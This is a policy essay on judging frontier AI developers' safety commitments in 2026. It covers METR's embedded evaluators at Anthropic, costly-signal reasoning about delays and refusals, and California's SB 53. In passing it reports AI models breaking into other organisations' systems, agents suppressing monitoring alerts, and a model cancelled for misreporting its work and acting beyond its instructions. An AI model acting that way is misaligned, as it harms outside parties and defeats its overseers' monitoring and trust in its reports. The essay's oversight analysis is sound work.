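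METR got the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. That is more than they know about an ordinary system card.

| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic did to the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
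| May 2026, automated research | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Redacted nothing | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report | Redacted nothing | Risk probably low, but the report far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redacted most of the key evidence | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

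The table suggests that evaluators who see more can reach better conclusions but can share less of the evidence, so the public has to trust them more. Their independence therefore matters most when they have the most access.

The last verdict in the table comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the models had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

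Anthropic's public and private wording differed on how much AI had sped up its research. In August the company publicly acknowledged a considerable speedup, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that report was just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

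The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin when Anthropic thought there might be none. A check based only on public information, like the one applied to the White House pledges, would have shown that Anthropic published its estimate, but not that the company doubted the margin.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He said Anthropic was committing to this immediately, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how they are trained.

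About a month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked that summer.

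*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, though it can still require them to remove certain sensitive details. Giving up the veto is a real concession by Anthropic, which could still block the review of 20 October that METR had agreed to under older terms. METR had said in May that it aimed to publish without a veto.

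Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), cites the arrangement as a unilateral commitment that Anthropic has begun to carry out. The evidence supports this, with two qualifications. First, METR's staff started the work behind the November assessment on 12 August, before Amodei made the commitment, so the commitment can't have prompted it. Second, METR's November publications are about how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating and how dangerous that is. They are relevant to whether the company has crossed one of its own thresholds, but they aren't a general audit of whether it keeps its commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

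Outside scrutiny had already helped to uncover one break-in by accident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the company found no further cases as serious.

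Anthropic had already searched once and published its findings, and it discovered that it had missed the fourth incident only because it had to hand the records to somebody else. It might have found the incident eventually anyway. This kind of benefit never appears in a compliance score, and it doesn't depend on the evaluators being free to publish everything.

A month before the evaluators' arrival was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thought an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

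METR's later conduct weakens the first charge. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called the company's evidence far from adequate, or suggested that its models had crossed a warning threshold. But friendship can also affect which questions people ask and how long they pursue them, and a published report can't rule that out. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, especially if they examined the same evidence separately. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point to TechCrunch. EconoTimes summarises her as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

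Six people also can't follow everything at a company with thousands of employees, so they should start with the promise whose breach would do the most harm. At Anthropic, that means checking the judgement that a model is below a threshold, because the strictest requirements depend on that judgement.

It is also unclear how many developers will grant such access. For a pilot study in February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI has since let in embedded evaluators too. But a developer with something to hide can decline to take part and so receive no critical review. Wang and colleagues' method covers every signatory, whether or not it cooperates. An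 assessor who used only the deeper, inside reviews would list the most faults for the most open company.

Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic could remove its evaluators, and it doesn't have to fix what METR finds. Anthropic could narrow the difference by publishing a contract that guarantees access for a fixed term, requires METR to announce any reduction in that access, and sets a deadline for Anthropic to respond publicly to each finding.

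## What a developer's sacrifices show

Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices although no law required it to, and it has put up with some embarrassing findings as a result. People often cite such sacrifices as evidence that a developer means what it says about safety. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed models, turned customers away and stopped training runs. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the developer gave up and on who else would have been willing to make the same sacrifice.

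### Why cost can be evidence

A costly signal is an act from which observers can infer that someone has a certain quality, because people without that quality would find the act too hard or expensive. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught her nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree much harder to get.

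Suppose that Alder, which is careful, and Dogwood, which isn't, both want the public's trust, and that trust is worth 100 to either of them. An outside audit would cost Alder 60, mostly in staff time. It would cost Dogwood 150, because the auditor would find problems that Dogwood would then have to fix. Alder agrees to the audit and ends up 40 ahead. Dogwood would end up 50 behind, so it refuses, and observers can tell the two companies apart without seeing inside either. The general condition is:

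cost to a careful developer < value of being trusted < cost to a careless developer

The audit stops working as a signal if trust becomes valuable enough. If trust were worth 200, Dogwood would gain 50 by agreeing to it, and both companies would have the same certificate. A company about to sell shares to the public has more to gain from trust than usual. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in August 2026.

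Expense alone isn't enough either. If Alder and Dogwood each gave 60 to charity and won the public's trust by it, both would come out 40 ahead, and the gift would show only that they could afford it. To distinguish the careful company from the careless one, a sacrifice has to cost the careless one more.

A delay can cost a committed company less than an uncommitted one because of the commitment itself. Suppose that delaying a model would lose either Alder or Dogwood 120 in sales. Alder cares about the people the model might hurt, and preventing the harm is worth 50 to it, so its net cost is 70. Dogwood doesn't share that concern, so its cost is the full 120. If the trust gained by waiting is worth 100 to each company, only Alder will wait.

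### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this reasoning to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
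| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing models |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Continuing to verify AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

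The definition best fits tied hands, where a company loses something if it backs down. Money spent on a testing facility is gone whether or not the company later backs down. The spending still suggests that the company plans to do the testing, since few companies would build a laboratory they didn't plan to use, but it gives the company little further reason to keep its word.

How strongly a promise binds a developer depends on the penalty for breaking it. Much of what developers have published binds them only weakly, because they can rewrite their policies without losing many customers or employees.

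Instalment costs are harder to fake because the company has to keep paying them. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work. That is a substantial recurring expense, but it works as a signal only while outsiders can check that OpenAI is still paying it.

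CSET's report also looked at how companies had released language models. It praised Anthropic for holding back its first chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released a similarly capable product, and it treated Anthropic's lost income as an instalment cost. Helen Toner, a co-author, was then on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI while praising its rival, so at least one chief executive thought such comparisons could harm his company.

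### How far a sacrifice should change an observer's mind

Real sacrifices seldom distinguish developers as clearly as the audit distinguishes Alder from Dogwood, because some committed developers won't make a given sacrifice and some uncommitted ones will. An observer therefore has to estimate how often each kind of developer would make that sacrifice.

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 are committed to safety and 100 aren't. When safety calls for a delay, 60 of the committed developers and 20 of the uncommitted ones delay. Of the 80 that delay, 60 are committed, so an observer who sees a developer delay should be 75% confident that it is committed, up from 50%. If delays attract admiring headlines, the publicity might raise the number of uncommitted developers that delay from 20 to 50. Then 60 of the 110 that delay would be committed, and the observer's confidence should rise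 only to about 55%.

The same calculation in symbols is:

odds after the act = odds before × (chance a committed developer would do it ÷ chance an uncommitted one would)

Committed developers are 3 times as likely as uncommitted ones to delay in the first case, and 1.2 times as likely in the second. The delay costs the same in both cases, and committed developers are equally willing to make it, but uncommitted developers are more willing to make it in the second. Someone who defends a company by describing how much a decision cost therefore gives an observer only half of the information they need. The observer also needs to know how likely an uncommitted company would have been to make the same decision.

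Failing to delay is also evidence. In the first case, 40 committed and 80 uncommitted developers go ahead, so confidence that a developer is committed should fall to 33% if it goes ahead. This holds only if the situation called for a delay, and a developer with good safeguards may not have needed one.

Only a handful of AI developers exist, so any percentages for them are guesses. Writing the guesses down is still useful because it makes people say what they think an uncommitted company would have done.

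### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode and Dario Amodei of Anthropic exchanged lists of the company's decisions. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, and on 19 October Calvin wrote that the company's response to the criticism was still avoiding the main issue. Amodei answered on X two days later, listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the post had more than 800,000 views within hours.

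| Amodei's example | What it cost Anthropic | Who benefited | Would a profit-seeker have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to pass California's SB 53 | Political risk, when AI regulation was unpopular | The public, and Anthropic a little, since it already had a framework | Possibly |
| Very strict filters on biology | Some customers | Anyone a biological weapon might hurt | Weaker filters, probably |
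| Keeping Mythos from general release for four months | Sales and part of its lead | People defending computer systems | Probably not for so long |
| Calling for mandatory testing and power to block dangerous models | Some political goodwill | The public, if Congress acts | Possibly |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government business | People whom the military might spy on or target | Probably not |
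| Supporting limits on chip exports | Some political goodwill | The United States, and Anthropic, since the limits slow Chinese rivals | Yes |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Sales | The United States, and Anthropic, if it makes copying its models harder | Possibly |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time and bad publicity | Outside researchers and regulators | Shorter ones |
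| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Whoever the fund helps | Possibly |

The best evidence in the table comes from Mythos, the biology filters and the Pentagon. According to Constantin, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long time in this industry, and an uncommitted company might have waited only a few weeks, for fear of lawsuits. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

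The filters, by contrast, are persuasive because they annoy customers every day. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about them and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A company that was strict only for publicity would have an incentive to loosen the filters once the press coverage ended.

The gift of stock is much weaker evidence, although it may be the most expensive item on the list. Like the charitable gift by Alder and Dogwood, it is worth the same whether or not the company giving it is careful with its models.

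Calvin's list is evidence for the opposite conclusion. A profit-seeker would have done everything on it, and most of the benefit went to Anthropic. Anthropic spent a great deal of money on the first four items, but as investments, and the rest had few downsides for the company until critics noticed them. But if a committed developer would have done these things too, the list doesn't help distinguish one kind of developer from the other.

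| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer | Would a committed developer have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Started a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business | Yes, if it believed it had to stay at the frontier |
| Signed deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business | The same |
| Let Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Only with very good monitoring |
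| Spent heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | Hard to reconcile with its warnings |
| Dropped its unilateral promise to pause | It needed flexibility | Possibly |
| Wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on internal use of models | It needed flexibility | Possibly, if the stricter framework stayed in force |
| Told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained Claude's hacking incidents | Could have been handled better | Not if it knew the explanation was incomplete |
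| Commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Yes, if it believed so |
| Drafted a bill that would override much state law | Could have been handled better | Only if the federal rules were clearly stronger |

Amodei also said that the first four items came before his public call in September for a slower pace. This is a weak defence, because Anthropic had been warning about the dangers of powerful AI for years by then.

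Comparing the lists is more informative than reading either alone. In June Amodei published an essay on AI policy, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes as a call for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He counts the essay among the nine sacrifices. But on Calvin's reading, the bill Anthropic drafted later that year would have required the government to meet an enormously high standard before blocking a model. If he is right, Amodei publicly took a position that involved a sacrifice, and Anthropic moved away from it in a draft it hadn't meant the public to see. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, so Calvin's reading isn't the only possible one.

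Amodei complained that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. The complaint is fair, because a critic who can always find such a motive will never count anything as evidence of good faith. Critics should therefore say in advance what evidence they would accept. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that the nine decisions were expensive and doesn't think any was a scheme. But he suspects that in several cases the company was forced to act by other legitimate considerations, including some the public can't see. A forced sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment, because an uncommitted company would have had to make it too.

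The length of Amodei's list adds less evidence of commitment than it seems to. Suppose a committed company was 1.2 times as likely as an uncommitted one to make each decision. If the nine decisions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 5.2 and raise an observer's confidence that the company is committed from 50% to 84%. But if a single motive, such as a wish to be known as the safe company, could explain them all, the ninth decision adds almost nothing to the first. Decisions that this motive explains badly add the most evidence. Amodei also picked the nine from a year of decisions, and Calvin picked his own examples. A fairer sample would include every occasion in the year when safety staff asked for something expensive, and only Anthropic could compile it.

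### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 gave the company a deadline to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

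Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend, and the refusal was popular with many AI researchers, whom every developer is trying to hire. But a sacrifice has to be judged by what the company expected when it made it, and Anthropic knew about the threat before it decided, while it could only guess at these benefits. Few firms interested only in profit would have risked a fight with the federal government for the chance of a brief rise in app downloads. If 30% of committed developers and 5% of uncommitted ones would have refused, the likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise an observer's probability that Anthropic is committed from 50% to 86%.

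That confidence extends only to the commitment Anthropic was defending. The dispute was about what a customer could do with Claude, not whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model. Three days before Trump's order, the company had published the version of its policy that removed its promise to stop. Anthropic therefore made a large sacrifice to keep one commitment in the same week that it gave up another, and an observer who inferred from the sacrifice that the company kept its promises in general would have been wrong.

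### What OpenAI stopped in August and September 2026

OpenAI's halts are easy to confuse, because they overlapped and involved two models with similar names.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | From just after the Hugging Face attack; some resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls | To contain its models |
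| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold by 18 August, restarted on 28 August | To gather evidence that its models behaved as intended |
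| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | The model deceived users and exceeded its instructions |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some of this training. But OpenAI's post that day described the two-week pause in the past tense, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates it to the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The largest run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

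The Astra halt is the clearest case so far of a written commitment stopping work at a leading developer. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing development, as its framework required. OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain, when a less careful company could have waited for more tests. It later confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

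The halt was also short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A brief halt can be enough if the company uses it to fix the problem. OpenAI reported that in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

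A company with no commitment to safety would have done some of this too. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and any business would have repaired the systems that let it happen. OpenAI also told the White House about its plans at a time when officials were paying close attention. The limits on Astra's release may have earned money. At first OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the model's full hacking abilities, with other defenders to follow, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The hold on the largest training run is the hardest step to explain as publicity or repair, because the hold continued after the two-week pause and delayed models that had no part in the attack.

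In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due to launch in October. It was better than its predecessor at writing and at long tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. Jain also said it was more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

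These faults are dangerous, and they would also make the model a bad product. Businesses won't keep paying for an assistant that lies about its work, so a company with no interest in safety might also have cancelled the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

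Delays that OpenAI didn't announce are better evidence about the company. For example, its safety committee twice formally requested a delay, and the company can't have agreed to those requests for the publicity, because the public learned of them only through a lawsuit. Sacrifices that a company makes in private and that later come out through testimony or outside evaluators deserve more weight than ones it announces.

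### Anthropic's delay in November

In August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic maintained that its safety measures were good enough to continue. It had argued in June against stopping alone. In Anthropic's view, as summarised by Quartz (2026), a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead, and a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Altman, by contrast, wrote in August that the whole field had to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

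On 30 November Anthropic slowed down alone after all. News reports differed on what it had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a training delay. The most specific account, quoted from TechCrunch in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), is that Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks to give itself time to improve its security.

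A company that holds back a finished model loses sales at once, while one that postpones pre-training loses them months later and may catch up in the meantime. A delay in training is also harder to verify, because the company never published its original schedule. If the chips or data wouldn't have been ready any sooner, the company sacrificed nothing by waiting. An evaluator inside the company could check this by looking at its plans from before the delay.

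At the same time, Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

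Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei proposes for the law would total between 360 and 540. Anthropic accurately calls its own wait a first small step and an experiment. A company can consistently favour a longer wait for everyone while adopting a shorter one alone, but the gap indicates how much it is willing to lose to competitors to reduce this particular danger.

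Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, to $98.85. They had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) adds that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Even an uncommitted company would therefore have had good reason to announce a pause, both to please investors and to answer critics, which puts the case closer to 55% than to 75%. But one morning's trading proves little, and Anthropic couldn't have been sure that investors would welcome a delay. A sacrifice can also be sincere even if it is rewarded. If customers and shareholders regularly paid more for careful companies, the world would be safer, but it would be harder to tell which companies were careful by choice.

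*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues more cynically that a call to slow the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat" because it protects the companies already there. This criticism applies better to a law that would hold back newcomers than to Anthropic's own delay, which helps every competitor that keeps going.

The size of a sacrifice does not determine how much it improves safety. A developer could prove its sincerity by publicly destroying a billion dollars without making anyone safer. Repairing a flaw in a research system might take an engineer one afternoon and prevent a disaster, while revealing nothing about the company's character. Assessors should therefore ask how much danger each sacrifice removed, as well as what it shows about the company.

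### The race to the top

Both of Amodei's defences, of the nine decisions and of the items on Calvin's list, rest on the strategy he calls the race to the top. In his November essay Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

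1. Several developers will build powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part.
2. How dangerous the result is depends on how they build it.
3. Developers compete for staff, customers and good publicity, so they copy safety practices that win these for a rival.
4. They copy a leading company more readily than one that trails.
5. The safety gained in this way outweighs the harm a careful company does by speeding up the field.
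6. Therefore a careful company should build AI at the frontier.

Amodei supports the third premise with his experience of hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is also consistent with the premise.

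But companies copy easy practices more readily than ones that require a large sacrifice. Publishing a framework won a developer praise for a few weeks of work, and about a dozen now have one. Holding back a finished model for four months is a much larger sacrifice and has had fewer imitators. The pressure to copy also weakens the signal, because it gives uncommitted companies a selfish reason to behave like committed ones, and once they do, the behaviour no longer distinguishes the two. Anthropic may want its rivals to copy its sacrifices, but if they do, those sacrifices will soon stop setting it apart.

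The fifth premise is the weakest, and Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in it, because being ahead accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that some of the research needed to make AI safe is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up. If the problem needs ten years of serial work and dangerous AI is eight years away, the field is two years short. A careful company that joins the race may double the number of safety researchers, but if it also brings dangerous AI forward by a year, the shortfall grows to three years, and research that many people can do at once can't make up for it.

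The argument depends on how much serial work remains, and nobody knows. If well-funded teams studying the latest models can solve most of the problem, as Anthropic's strategy assumes, a careful leader could do more good than harm. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* grants that Anthropic's sacrifices are good enough evidence that the company sincerely thinks a slowdown of six to twelve months may be necessary. But it also raises the possibility that ten to thirty years of serial research are needed, which would make those sacrifices far too small. Anthropic has never suggested that it might have to stop for a decade.

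In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policy. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that good choices by American companies won't be enough without an international agreement, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The pause would be a costly signal between countries, and if it worked, it would make the first premise false.

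The race to the top also makes a developer a poor judge of its own motives. A company that merely wanted to win would build the same new data centre as a company that believes it must lead for everyone's sake, but the second company will see building it as a duty. It may also see a rival's restraint as a tactic, since it already regards the rival as less serious about safety. In *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, White quotes a critic who thinks that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company doesn't see them as justifications. According to the critic, Anthropic really believes that it is the only developer sufficiently worried about superintelligence, and this belief excuses "decision after decision, policy after policy".

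A company could pass every test for good faith and still be wrong about whether the world needs it to lead AI development. One safeguard is for its staff to imagine that their own company had done what a rival did. Before Anthropic's staff dismiss OpenAI's August halt as damage control after an embarrassing attack, they should ask how they would have described the same halt at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff should do the same with Anthropic's delay in November.

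Observers can also judge a developer's commitment to safety by what it gave up. A company devoted to leading will sacrifice money, customers and political favour, because it can lose all of these and still lead. Giving up the lead itself is more revealing. By that standard, Anthropic's four-month wait with Mythos is better evidence than its gift of stock, and a training run stopped while rivals kept training is better evidence than either.

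## When breaking a commitment breaks the law

Observers learn most about a developer from the sacrifices it makes voluntarily. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to keep some of their promises, and in November 2026 it sued OpenAI, partly over assurances the company had given the public. The threat of a lawsuit discourages developers from breaking promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

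### How a voluntary statement acquires legal force

A developer that posts a safety policy on its website usually hasn't made a contract, because nobody has given it anything in return. A court can still hold the developer to the policy in several ways.

A developer may sign an agreement with an authority, as OpenAI did with California in 2025 over the powers of its board. A legislature may require companies to follow whatever policy they publish. A regulator may accept a voluntary code as proof that a company has met a legal duty. Older laws also forbid businesses to mislead people, whether about their products or their safety practices. The White House Accord carries no penalty of its own, but a state could sue a company that announced an outside audit under the Accord and never held one.

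### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislature chose to make companies follow their own policies. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must:

1. Publish a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards and the risks of using its models internally.
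2. Comply with that framework.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
4. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.
5. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

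A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control.

SB 53's duty to comply is unusual because it lets the state act on a broken promise without showing that the company misled anybody. A ban on false statements works best against claims about the present, such as "we test every model", and less well against promises such as "we will test every model", which are neither true nor false when the company makes them.

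SB 53 also covers Google's excuse for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was that the release was only experimental. The law requires the report no later than the day the company makes the model available to others. The only exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a free public release would be hard to describe that way.

SB 53 is much weaker against a developer that withdraws a promise. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to give advance notice to people who relied on the old version.

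Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception and narrowing some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

Within a year, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but the narrowed law didn't cover the attack because no one was injured. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks it was a mistake to leave such an attack out, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

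An incident that hurts nobody still counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That might qualify, but the public can't find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

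In August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the law. Asking for a stricter law is easier than obeying one, but OpenAI will now find it awkward to resist the amendments it requested.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since followed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

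Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The main difficulty in enforcing SB 53 is finding out about a breach, and audits would help with that. California's Attorney General depends heavily on what the developer publishes and what its employees are willing to report, whereas an auditor can ask for the test results. However, if a company's framework is vague, an auditor cannot confirm that the company did anything specific.

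OpenAI has proposed writing all three state laws into federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology dates the proposal to 2 June 2026, when Congress was already considering a draft bill.

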